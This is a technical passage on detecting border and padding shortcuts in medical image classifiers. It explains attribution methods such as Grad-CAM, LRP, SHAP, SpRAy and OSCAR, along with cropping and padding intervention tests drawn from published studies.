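For many diagnostic networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical pictures after scaling. ResNets and DenseNets average their final feature maps, which gives every cell of a map the same gradient, w(c,k)/Z. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. The pictures are guaranteed to match only when the methods use the exact feature maps that the network averages. Common versions of DenseNet normalise the maps and set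 negative values to zero after the last convolution, so software that takes the maps before those steps can produce different pictures.

A cell's contribution also differs from that of the pixels beneath it, because each final cell collects information from an area much larger than its own square. HiResCAM assigns that information to the cell through which it entered the score. In the experiment with the dead strip, HiResCAM left the bottom 136 rows of the image blank, 61% of its area, although 82 of those rows could still influence the output. In a diagnostic network, the effect of a black bar could therefore appear one or more cells further in, over tissue.

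### Dividing the score among pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the class score as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the network until it reaches the pixels. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies, describe the principle behind all its versions: each node passes back as much relevance as it received. The basic rule divides a node's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

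R(j) = Σₖ R(k) · a(j) · w(j,k) / Σₙ a(n) · w(n,k)

Here a(j) is the activation of node j, w(j,k) is the weight of its connection to node k in the next layer, and the sum in the denominator covers all the inputs n to node k. If a node has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 4, those inputs receive relevances of 1 and 2 from it. A common variant adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Other variants treat positive and negative contributions differently, and Munroe and colleagues warn that the maps are sensitive to such settings.

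The ε version can miss black borders. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in networks that set negative activations to zero, this version is equivalent to multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. A pixel with the value zero then gets no relevance, however strongly the network depends on it. A black bar is therefore blank on the map even if it determines the diagnosis, unless the developers have shifted the brightness scale so that zero is mid-grey, in which case mid-grey areas are blank instead.

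Methods that rely on gradients can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A gradient-based map therefore assigns the feature no importance, although it produced the entire output. Grad-CAM avoids one common cause of this by using the score before softmax, but the same flattening can happen in any layer.

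Integrated gradients, a method that Lucas and colleagues build on, averages the gradient over a series of images that change gradually from a blank baseline to the real scan:

IG(i) = (x(i) − baseline(i)) × average gradient at pixel i

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct answer of 1. The method usually needs between 50 and 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. If the baseline is a black image, every pixel in a black bar equals its baseline and the formula again gives zero, a problem that a grey baseline avoids.

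### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. The software covers one patch, runs the image again and records the fall in the score:

occlusion(P) = score(image) − score(image with patch P covered)

Occluding a 224 × 224 pixel image with 32 × 32 pixel tiles takes 49 runs of the network, plus one for the original. Moving the tile eight pixels at a time gives a smoother map but takes 625 runs. A 256 × 256 × 256 voxel brain scan takes 512 runs even with 32-voxel blocks that do not overlap. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects much as occlusion did, typically with a tenth of the computation or less.

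A covered image also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange, not because the patch was important. Munroe and colleagues note that the result also depends on the patch's size and the cover's brightness. Black is a common cover but a bad choice here, because a black patch over a black bar changes nothing. They describe an alternative called the Swap Test, which copies a patch from the patient's scan into the same place in a healthy person's scan, records the change in the score and averages the result over several healthy scans. The altered images look more natural, although a copied strip of border can still leave a visible seam.

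Occluding one patch at a time fails when two patches carry the same information, as the bars on the left and right of a padded scan do. Suppose a network adds 4 points to the disease score if it detects at least one bar. Covering either bar leaves the other in place, so the score does not change and both bars get a value of zero.

SHAP handles this case by applying the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For patch i among n patches,

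φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of other patches, |S| is the number of patches in it, and f(S) is the score when only the patches in S are visible. The first bracket makes the formula an average over all the orders in which the patches could appear. The left bar adds 4 points when it comes before the right one and nothing when it comes after, so its value is 2. The right bar also gets 2, and together they account for the full 4 points.

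For 49 patches there are about 563 trillion possible sets, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. Questions about borders rarely require that much detail. Dividing the image into four edge bands and the centre gives five patches and only 32 sets, few enough to compute the values exactly. The software still has to fill the hidden patches with something, so the choice of fill matters as much as it does for occlusion.

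### Trained attention gates

Everything in the table above analyses a network after training. An attention gate is part of the network itself. Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Gated Networks*, added gates to a classifier that identifies standard views in fetal ultrasound. For every cell i, a gate computes a coefficient and multiplies the cell's activations by it:

β(i) = σ( ψ · max(0, U·x(i) + V·h + b) + d )

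gated x(i) = β(i) · x(i)

Here x(i) is the list of activations at the cell, and h carries context from a deeper, coarser layer. U, V, ψ, b and d are parameters trained along with the rest of the network. The function σ puts the coefficients on a common scale, such as 0 to 1. A cell with a coefficient of zero passes nothing through the gate.

Forming a map from the coefficients takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes them. In the smallest version of the ultrasound classifier, the gates increased the number of learned values from 0.16 to 0.18 million and the time for a forward pass from 1.36 to 1.92 milliseconds. They raised the F1 score from 0.899 to 0.922 in that version, but by only 0.002 in the largest.

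A gate's map shows which features the network let through, not which ones raised the score. In this design the coefficients are the same for every class and have no sign, so a bright cell may raise a diagnosis's score, lower it or contain features that later layers ignore. Some information also bypasses the gates. The final layer of the ultrasound network received two gated summaries of the image and one ungated average of its coarsest feature maps, so a border cue could reach the output through that average without appearing on the gate's map.

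Schlemper and colleagues cropped every frame to its central 208 × 272 pixels so that the network could not learn from the annotations around the ultrasound image, rather than relying on the gates to suppress borders. A developer whose network has gates should still compute one of the maps in the table, and can treat the gate's map as describing one step in the calculation.

### How coarse the map is

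On a 7 × 7 map of a 224-pixel image, each cell is 32 pixels wide. With the 28-column black bars from the earlier padding example, each outermost column of cells covers a whole bar and four columns of tissue. A high value there could come from the bar, the tissue or the line where they meet, and the map cannot show which. In a 3D network with cells 32 voxels wide, one cell covers 32,768 voxels.

There are several ways to get a finer map, and each has a drawback. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet and added a new convolutional layer, which doubled the map's resolution to 14 × 14 cells. The error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the network's first guess was wrong for 35.0% of photographs, up from 31.9%. They also had to retrain the network, which is a serious problem when investigating shortcuts because the retrained network may not have the same shortcuts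 as the one being investigated.

Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer requires no retraining and can also give cells 16 pixels wide. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers distinguish much less well between classes, and HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold at those layers. For a thin bar, occlusion often works better because the patch can have any shape. A strip of exactly 28 columns covers the bar without covering any tissue.

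### Borders that the map itself produces

An attention map can highlight the edge of an image even if the border carries no information about the disease. One cause is zero padding of the feature maps. Kim and colleagues noticed this effect while developing RectGrad, a pixel-level method that passes gradients back only through nodes where activation times gradient exceeds a threshold. When zero is an unusual value for a layer's input, the padding occasionally produces very high activations along the border. The border nodes then exceed the threshold, and the map highlights the edge instead of the object.

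Their remedy, which they call the padding trick, sets the gradient along the border to zero before each backward step through a padded convolution. They acknowledge that this could make real features near the edge look faint, but they did not find it a significant problem in their experiments, which used everyday photographs where the object is usually near the centre. In a search for border shortcuts, the trick could erase the evidence the developer is looking for, so the developer should turn it off or compare maps with and without it.

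Strong border activations also occur in networks other than Kim's. Islam and colleagues observed larger activations near the boundary with zero padding than without it. The edge lines that Alsallakh and colleagues found in the traffic-light detector also appeared in ResNet-18, and they were strongest in the deeper layers, which Grad-CAM normally uses.

It is debatable whether such activations are an error. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a group of units in a model of neural activity that responded strongly to every stimulus. The researchers traced the group to padding at the edges of the feature maps, and it disappeared when they sampled only the central regions. They still kept the edge units in their main analysis because they considered these units part of how the network normally operates.

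The same reasoning applies to a diagnostic network that averages its final maps. A rim of high activations contributes to the score, but if the rim is the same for every patient, it acts like a larger constant b(c) and cannot help separate the sick from the healthy. The colour at the rim then shows its contribution accurately but is not evidence of a shortcut. The rim could be a shortcut only if its value differed between patients.

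Kim and colleagues produced a similar highlight by replacing the top left corner of every training image in a set of small photographs with a 10 × 10 patch of random noise, which held no information about the class. Accuracy barely changed, yet maps of the plain gradient had non-zero values in the patch. Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful. But a non-zero gradient means that the score would change if the noise changed, so the maps may simply show that the network was sensitive to the corner, even though it had learned nothing useful from it.

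Enlarging the map spreads colour between neighbouring cells, because software usually fills in the values between cell centres by linear interpolation. Suppose the outermost cell of a 7 × 7 map is zero and the next cell inward, over the lung, is 1. Their centres lie 16 and 48 pixels from the edge of the image, so the value at the inner edge of a 28-pixel bar is (28 − 16)/32, or about 0.38, even though the bar's own cell is zero.

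The colour scale can also make borders look bright. Most software divides each map by its own maximum, so every map runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the border has a raw value of 0.5 in two patients. The first has a lesion with a value of 10, so the border appears at 5% of full colour. The second has no lesion, and the next highest value is 0.4, so the border becomes the brightest part of the map. A reader comparing the two maps could conclude that the network switched from the lesion to the border, although the border contributed the same amount to both. Disease maps of healthy patients are therefore especially prone to bright borders.

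### Quick controls

Four checks take little time on a handful of scans and can rule out many of these false borders.

1. Look at the unscaled values. Record the raw value at the border and the maximum of the map next to the class score, and keep the negative values. In a network that averages its final maps, the sum of the border cells divided by the number of cells gives the border's contribution in points of the score.

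2. Run a blank input, such as a uniform grey image without bars, and compute its map on the same raw scale. Any rim on that map comes from padding and learned constants, since the image has no border of its own. If patients' maps have a rim of about the same height, the network probably supplies it. An all-black image is a poor substitute for padding: *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) argues that the two act differently, because padding is zero in every layer while black pixels can take on other values after the first. A blank image is also unlike any scan, so a mismatch between the rims is weaker evidence than a match.

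3. Compute the map at another layer. The software used in the Costa Rican study can do this for all convolutional layers at once, as Gotkowski and colleagues describe. A rim caused by padding tends to follow the grid of cells, so it may be 32 pixels wide at the last layer and 16 at an earlier one. Colour caused by a 28-pixel bar should settle on the bar as the cells get smaller.

4. Use a second method that works differently. On a ResNet or DenseNet, agreement between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the last layer confirms nothing, because the two are the same calculation. Occlusion is a better partner, with a strip the shape of the border and a cover that isn't black. If there are bars on both sides, the strips should cover them together as well as separately.

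## Finding a border pattern across a whole data set

A developer who sees no bright border in a handful of attention maps has learned little, because a shortcut may affect only some of the scans. If 5% of the maps have a border pattern, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them, and the developer would need to sample 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Hand-picked maps can also exaggerate a pattern. The Costa Rican researchers reported that their maps sometimes highlighted the skull, which could mean 2% of the scans or 40%.

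*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also argues that explanations of individual predictions cannot establish that a network consistently avoids shortcuts. Establishing this requires searching the whole data set. The developer samples scans by class, hospital and whether the prediction was correct, then averages their maps and measures how much of the attribution lies at the border. The developer then compares the result with a baseline and clusters the maps.

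### Sampling and averaging the maps

Separating scans by diagnosis (two), hospital (two), and whether the prediction was correct gives eight groups to sample. About 100 scans per group is a reasonable start, with one scan per patient so that repeat visits don't count as independent evidence. If the measured value has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across scans, the average of 100 scans is accurate to about 3 points either way. Some groups, usually the errors, will have fewer than 100 scans, and the developer should use all of them.

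Every map has to explain the same output, such as the disease score. Some software explains whichever class the network predicted, so the map of a patient classified as healthy would show evidence for health. Comparing that map with one from a patient classified as diseased would mix evidence for health with evidence for disease.

Averaging the attention maps within a group blurs features whose position varies from patient to patient, so it works better for borders, which occupy the same part of every image, than for lesions. Dividing each map by the sum of its values before averaging prevents a few scans with very large values from dominating the result.

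In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically. Both classified everyday photographs. For photographs of horses, the network's average map was brightest around the centre. The Fisher vector classifier's average map was brightest along the bottom and in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright notice. This classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers erased the notice from one of these photographs, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they pasted the notice onto a picture of the car. Researchers had used this collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the link.

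### Measuring the border share

An average map shows where to look, but comparing groups requires a number. The border share is the fraction of a map's positive attribution that falls in a chosen band along the edge:

border share = Σ over border cells of max(0, M(i)) / Σ over all cells of max(0, M(i))

Here M(i) is the map's value at cell i. A border share of 40% sounds high, but its meaning depends on how much of the map the band covers. On an n × n map, the outer ring has 4(n − 1) of the n² cells, and a completely uniform map would have this border share:

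| Size of map | Cells in the outer ring | Border share of a uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 24 of 49 | 49% |
| 14 × 14 | 52 of 196 | 27% |
| 28 × 28 | 108 of 784 | 14% |

A share of 40% is therefore below the baseline on a 7 × 7 map and well above it on a 14 × 14 map. The outer ring also covers less of the image on the finer map. On a 224-pixel image, it is 32 pixels wide on the 7 × 7 map and 16 pixels wide on the 14 × 14 map. A band two cells wide on the 14 × 14 map covers the same 32 pixels and contains 96 of the 196 cells, so its baseline is again 49%. If a pixel-level map is available, the band can follow the padding exactly. For two bars of 28 columns each on a 224-pixel image, the baseline is 25%.

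Lapuschkin and colleagues corrected for area with a ratio instead. They averaged the relevance of only the pixels with positive relevance, then divided the average outside the box around an object by the average inside it. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages are equal. A border with one very bright pixel and nothing else would get a high ratio but a small border share, because the share depends on the number of highlighted pixels as well as their strength.

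A uniform map is only a rough guide to what a sound network would produce. The lungs fill the middle of a chest X-ray, so a network that used only the lungs might have a border share well below the uniform map's 49%. Feature-map padding can also raise the share in every patient without affecting the diagnosis. Differences in border share between groups are therefore more informative than a single figure.

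#### A comparison between classes

The two hospitals from the earlier padding example can serve again. Hospital A, whose scans have black bars, contributed 800 diseased and 200 healthy patients, and hospital B contributed 100 and 900. Suppose the average border shares on a 7 × 7 map are as follows:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, black bars | 62% | 62% |
| Hospital B, no bars | 42% | 42% |
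| Both, weighted by number of patients | 60% | 46% |

Across the whole collection, diseased patients have a border share 14 points higher than healthy ones, but within each hospital the difference is zero. The network could still be relying on the bars, because a rule based on them would treat all of hospital A's patients alike and produce exactly this table. The border share is 62% with bars and 42% without, and this difference between the rows is suspicious.

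The sampling scheme can hide the difference between classes. If the developer draws 100 scans from each of the four groups and pools them without weighting, both classes have an average share of 52%. The developer should either weight the groups by their real proportions in any pooled figure or compare the groups one hospital at a time.

A difference between the classes within one hospital would need another explanation. Sicker patients might have portable X-rays with different margins, or the network might be responding to real disease near the edge of the image. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the developer can shuffle the diagnoses among that hospital's patients several thousand times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

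The developer should also check errors separately. If the bars cause false positives, healthy patients at hospital A whom the network labelled diseased should have a larger share of attribution at the border than those it labelled correctly. But the share, like the colour scale, can make a border look stronger just because the rest of the map is weaker, so the developer should also record the border's contribution in points if the attribution method provides it.

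### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues made early medical use of averaged maps in a 2018 study. Their pneumonia network did well on pooled X-rays from two hospitals partly because the hospitals had different pneumonia rates. To find out what distinguished the hospitals' images, they trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

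For 100 of the NIH images, they calculated how strongly each cell of the 7 × 7 map would identify the hospital by itself, then averaged the results. As described earlier, the corners stood out, but an average of 36 cells per image were each sufficient to identify the hospital. Since the outer ring has only 24 cells, at least 12 of the 25 inner cells must have been sufficient on average. A developer who looked only at the bright corners would have missed most of the cells that could identify the hospital.

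The average map could not show what was in the corners. When nearly every cell is strong, a local marker barely stands out, so the researchers subtracted the mean from individual maps. Some of the remaining highlights fell on metal tokens, which technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side.

These maps explain the network that identified hospitals, so they show only that the corners contained a usable cue. The evidence that the separate pneumonia network used hospital differences comes from the tests with altered disease rates. The network trained on both hospitals also had a lower AUC on images from Indiana (0.815) than on the pooled images.

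Training a network to predict an image's source is itself a screening step that takes little effort. After a network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient X-rays, the researchers reviewed the images by hand and only then noticed that the emergency department's files had inverted brightness, with air appearing white, and distinctive text.

### Grouping the maps by similarity

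Averages can hide a pattern that affects a minority of scans. If 10% of the maps have a border share of 90% and the rest have 45%, the mean is 49.5%, close to the baseline for a 7 × 7 map. A histogram of the shares would show the pattern, but only if the developer had thought to measure the border.

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find such patterns without naming them in advance. It sorts attention maps into groups of similar maps, which a person then inspects:

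1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance inside each cell. This speeds up the analysis and makes it less sensitive to small shifts. The researchers got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Link each map to its k most similar maps, where k = log(n) for n maps, or about seven for 1,000 maps.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the pattern of links.
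5. Assign each map to a group, then look at the maps and images in each one.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

W(i,j) is the strength of the link between maps i and j, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the total strength of each map's links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups of maps with no links between them.

Suppose two of four maps highlight the border and the other two highlight a lesion, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair and none between the pairs. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Real groups usually have some links between them. If a link of strength 0.1 joins one map from each pair, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues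 used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

For the older classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues indicated four groups. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. Maps in the other two highlighted the copyright notice, one group in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The same analysis of the photographs produced a single dense group, because the notice covers too few pixels to affect the similarity of whole images. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) has since applied SpRAy to brain scans.

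### The aeroplane case

The analysis also uncovered a padding shortcut in the convolutional network. Lapuschkin and colleagues had taken a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection with 20 kinds of object. Its average precision was 88% on aeroplanes, compared with a mean of 72% over all 20 classes.

The network needed square inputs, so the researchers shrank each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels, then filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the photograph's edge. A wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight therefore had smooth blue strips added above and below.

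They had already inspected attention maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the effect. Their outside-to-inside ratio did not reveal it either, because for aeroplanes most of the network's relevance lay on the aeroplane. SpRAy did reveal it, because the eigenvalues for the aeroplane maps had several unusually large gaps and a two-dimensional plot of the maps showed a small separate cluster. The maps in that cluster had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges.

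The researchers then replaced the repeated pixels in the aeroplane photographs with mirrored image content, sky blue, one random colour per image or random noise. They also cropped some copies to a square, which needed no filling. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it the most and removed the highlights at the border of the maps, while leaving the centre almost unchanged. Sky blue lowered the score less than cropping and much less than random colours.

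A second test makes it less likely that the score fell only because noise makes a photograph look strange. In photographs without an aeroplane, smooth strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The effect was larger in about 3,800 wide photographs, with strips above and below, than in about 900 upright ones, with strips at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that plain top and bottom edges are typical of aeroplane photographs because a camera pointed at the sky leaves out roofs and other objects near the ground.

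The network had learned to treat smooth, sky-coloured borders as partial evidence of an aeroplane, though they were not its main evidence. The researchers warned that it might raise false alarms when a camera faces the sky, but they did not test this. The same mechanism applies to diagnosis, because padding that copies the edge of a scan also copies any difference between patients' edges, which gives a small cue more space in the image.

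SpRAy can miss borders that are always present. If every diseased scan has the same black bar, all the maps of that class may highlight the same area and form one group. The average map and the border share work better in that case.

### Software for clustering, and a planted corner cue

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source programs for this kind of analysis. Zennit computes the attention maps and lets developers choose different LRP rules for different layers. CoRelAy clusters the maps and stores intermediate results, so changing one setting doesn't require repeating the whole calculation. ViRelAy plots the results in a web browser, where each point is an image and neighbouring points have similar maps. Selecting a group of points shows the images with their maps overlaid.

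Anders and colleagues returned to the horse photographs to demonstrate the programs. The points for birds formed one even cloud, but those for horses included several outlying clusters, each with a slightly different copyright notice. The researchers already knew what they would find, so the demonstration shows that the software works but not how often a user would discover an unknown shortcut.

Their other experiment is more informative about borders. They built ten two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In one class of each task, they added a grey box of 2 × 2 pixels to the top left corner of half the training images. They trained five networks per task with the box and five without it. For testing, they put the box on every image of the other class. All the networks trained with the box were less accurate than their counterparts, so these networks had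 learned the shortcut.

Anders and colleagues then measured how cleanly the clusters of maps separated, using a score from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which introduced it to rank the classes of very large data sets so that people could inspect the most suspicious ones first. The planted box raised the score considerably in some of the ten tasks but not consistently. A low score therefore doesn't rule out even a simple cue in a fixed corner.

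### Comparing maps with those of a network trained on the cue

When the developer already suspects a particular cue, a second network can show where that cue is visible. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, call their version of this idea OSCAR. It compares three networks:

- the audited network, which may have learned a shortcut
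- a baseline network, trained for the same diagnosis on data in which the suspected cue is balanced between the classes
- a cue network, trained on the balanced data to predict the cue itself.

For each network, OSCAR divides every attention map into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution and takes each region's median rank across the test images. A regression then predicts the audited network's ranks from the baseline's, and another does the same for the cue network. The differences between actual and predicted ranks are the residuals, and OSCAR correlates the two sets:

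partial correlation = corr(residuals of audited network, residuals of cue network)

Suppose the baseline predicts that the top left corner will rank 30th for both networks, but it ranks 5th for the audited network and 3rd for the cue network. Both residuals are large and have the same sign, so the corner raises the correlation. A map of each region's contribution shows where the audited network departs from the baseline in the same direction as the cue network.

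For a border shortcut, the cue could be the hospital or the presence of black bars. Achara and colleagues used sex as the cue in their medical experiments. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on 10,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert. In this sample, all but 25 of the women had an effusion, and only 25 of the men did. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and on how they divided the image. In ADNI brain scans, where they similarly tied Alzheimer's disease to sex, the partial correlation was 0.89 over 95 anatomical regions.

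As exceptions rose to 40% of the X-ray training set, the partial correlation fell towards zero. Yet a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the ResNet-50's internal features, with an AUC of 0.924 when sex was most strongly linked to effusion and 0.909 when the data were balanced. OSCAR's correlation therefore followed the network's reliance on sex more closely than the presence of that information in its features did.

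Achara and colleagues also used the regional map to weaken the signal from suspicious regions inside the trained network. With one network design, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% on photographs of faces, but only from 26% to 30% on X-rays. With another design, it fell slightly on X-rays. They suspect the adjustment works less well when the disease does not appear in a fixed place, as with effusions.

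OSCAR requires images aligned so that each region means the same thing in every patient, and it tests only cues that someone has named and labelled. Its significance test may also overstate how unlikely a correlation is to arise by chance. Achara and colleagues shuffle the regions 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled regions give a correlation at least as strong. But a Grad-CAM map from the last block of a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells for a 224-pixel image, and they enlarged the map and divided it into more than 49 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar values, and shuffling destroys that similarity. The size of the correlation and its fall as the data become balanced are stronger evidence than the p-value.

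### Separating several shortcuts in one data set

A median over all patients can obscure shortcuts that occur in different places. If one hospital's scans have bars at the sides and another's have them above and below, the median may not show either pattern clearly. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore apply OSCAR's comparison to each image separately in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*.

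This produces two maps per image. The shortcut map shows where the audited network agrees with the cue network beyond what the baseline explains. The task map shows where it agrees with the baseline beyond what the cue network explains. Non-negative matrix factorisation then extracts eight recurring patterns and describes each image as a mixture of them, for instance 70% of one pattern and 30% of another. In chest X-rays, with sex again as the cue, the shortcut patterns concentrated around the breast shadow and the lower regions outside the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs.

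To find out whether the patterns help an auditor, Achara and colleagues used half the test images to estimate the error rate associated with each pattern. They then ranked the other half by expected error rate and examined the top 20%. A random selection of that size would contain 20% of the errors. Over five data sets and two network designs, the selected images contained between 31.5% and 73.8%. The highest figure came from photographs of birds, and the medical results were lower:

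| Medical data set | Cue tied to the diagnosis | Errors found, vision transformer | Errors found, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Lymph-node tissue | Medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| Skin lesions | Source collection | 40.2% | 31.5% |

The selected images were less stable than these percentages suggest. When the researchers retrained the networks from scratch, only 26% to 53% of the selected images were the same. An auditor could use the ranking to decide which scans to review first, but should not treat one selection as a complete list of affected patients.

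The skin-lesion data present a problem similar to padding, because one collection has photographs of 600 × 450 pixels and the other of 1,024 × 1,024. Achara and colleagues resized them all to 224 × 224, but a network still identified the source with 99% accuracy. The shortcut patterns varied, and some of the strongest regions were close to the lesion or overlapped it, so a search limited to the border share could miss them.

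Covering the shortcut regions had inconsistent effects. For the ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, covering the regions found with each image's own map narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 11.8 percentage points. For the vision transformer, it widened the gap by 3.2 points. Covering the task regions lowered accuracy in every data set, so the method seems better at locating evidence the network needs than at isolating shortcuts.

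The shortcut maps can also be misread at the border. A region contributes positively when the audited network and the cue network both rank it higher than the baseline predicts, but also when both rank it lower. A black bar could therefore look bright on the shortcut map because neither network relied on it. To distinguish the two cases, a reader can check the audited network's own attention map, where the bar would rank high in the first case and low in the second.

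## Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the border

A bright border on an attention map suggests that a network relies on the border, and intervention tests can check whether it does. Some take an afternoon with the trained network, while others need new training runs or images from another hospital. The table lists them in order of effort, starting with the easiest.

| Test | What it needs | Result that supports dependence | What else could produce that result |
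|---|---|---|---|
| Change the padding's colour or mode | The trained network | Scores move more than after a similar edit elsewhere | The new padding looks unfamiliar |
| Crop the border | The trained network | Scores move away from the class linked to the border | Cropping enlarges the lesion, distorts the image or removes tissue |
| Exchange borders between classes | Matched pairs of scans | Each score moves towards the class that supplied the new border | Seams, or real signs of disease inside the border |
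| Hide the region of interest | Outlines of the organ or lesion | AUC stays well above 0.5 | The outline reveals the hidden shape, or the disease is visible outside it |
| Train a network on the border alone | A new training run | AUC is well above 0.5, so the border holds a usable cue | The border contains real signs of disease |
| Run an external test | Labelled images from elsewhere | AUC falls | The patients, labels or equipment differ |

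The first three tests don't change the network, so they measure what that particular network depends on. Training a new network on altered images shows what information those images contain, but the original network may not use it. Developers can hide the region of interest when testing the existing network or when training a new one, and the published experiments include both.

### How to measure the effect

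Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so they can conceal a large effect. The log odds avoid this problem:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the network's probability of disease. If removing a border lowers p from 0.999 to 0.99, the log odds fall by 2.3. A drop from 0.90 to 0.60 is a much larger change in probability, but it lowers the log odds by only 1.8.

Almost any edit to an image changes the score a little, so each test needs a control, an edit of the same size and kind that leaves the suspected cue in place. The developer should also count how many diagnoses change, because AUC can stay the same when they do. AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores, so an edit that raises every score equally does not affect it.

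### Changing the padding

In the earlier two-hospital example, scans from hospital A have black bars and scans from hospital B do not. The developer can replace hospital A's bars with grey, noise or a mirror image of the neighbouring tissue, then run the same network again. If the network treats the bars as a sign of disease, its disease scores for hospital A's patients should fall, whether they are sick or healthy. If it uses only the bars, its AUC on the pooled scans would drop from 0.85 to 0.5.

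A grey bar may not be enough, because it still meets the tissue in a straight line that the network could detect. Mirrored tissue hides the line but creates anatomy that the network has never seen, so the score may change because the image is strange. If several fills all lower the score, as in the aeroplane case, the drop is less likely to be due to one odd fill.

It also helps to reverse the test by adding bars to hospital B's scans. If bars are the cue, the disease scores should rise, whereas a general reaction to strange images would be more likely to push the scores the same way in both tests. However, two 28-column bars cover a quarter of a 224-pixel scan, so a suitable control covers the same area with something other than a bar, such as mirrored tissue.

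Developers can also remove the padding if the network averages its final feature maps, because such a network accepts images of different sizes. Seo, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Poor-Laying Hen Identification by Integrating HVI Color-Space Transformation and Differentiable Histogram*, did this with networks that use photographs of heads and legs to identify hens that lay few eggs. Grad-CAM maps had highlighted the padding. In all four networks they tested, removing the padding lowered performance less than blacking out the background around the hens did. But removing the padding also reduced the images to 56% of their original area on average, so the networks averaged over smaller feature maps, and blacking out the background also created new outlines.

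### Cropping the border

Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, cropped black corners from images of skin lesions. They had trained networks to distinguish melanoma from nevi (ordinary moles), five on a collection called HAM and five on one called ISIC. The test images came from Hospital Pedro Hispano in Portugal, and most had black corners. The researchers cropped each image just enough to remove the corners and ran the same networks again:

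| Training collection | Test images | Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | Nevi correctly classified (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM | Original | 95.5% | 30.9% |
| HAM | Cropped | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| ISIC | Original | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| ISIC | Cropped | 67.5% | 89.4% |

Cropping helped the HAM networks and harmed the ISIC networks, but it made both less likely to diagnose melanoma. This fits the explanation Maron and colleagues favour, that black corners had been raising the melanoma score. They acknowledge that cropping also changes the resolution, distorts the image and can remove part of the lesion. Losing the lesion's edge could explain some of the melanomas that the ISIC networks missed.

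AUC barely reflected the problem. On the original images, the HAM networks had an AUC of 0.894, even though they labelled more than two thirds of the nevi as melanoma. Since most of the images had black corners, the corners could have raised nearly all the scores without changing their order much.

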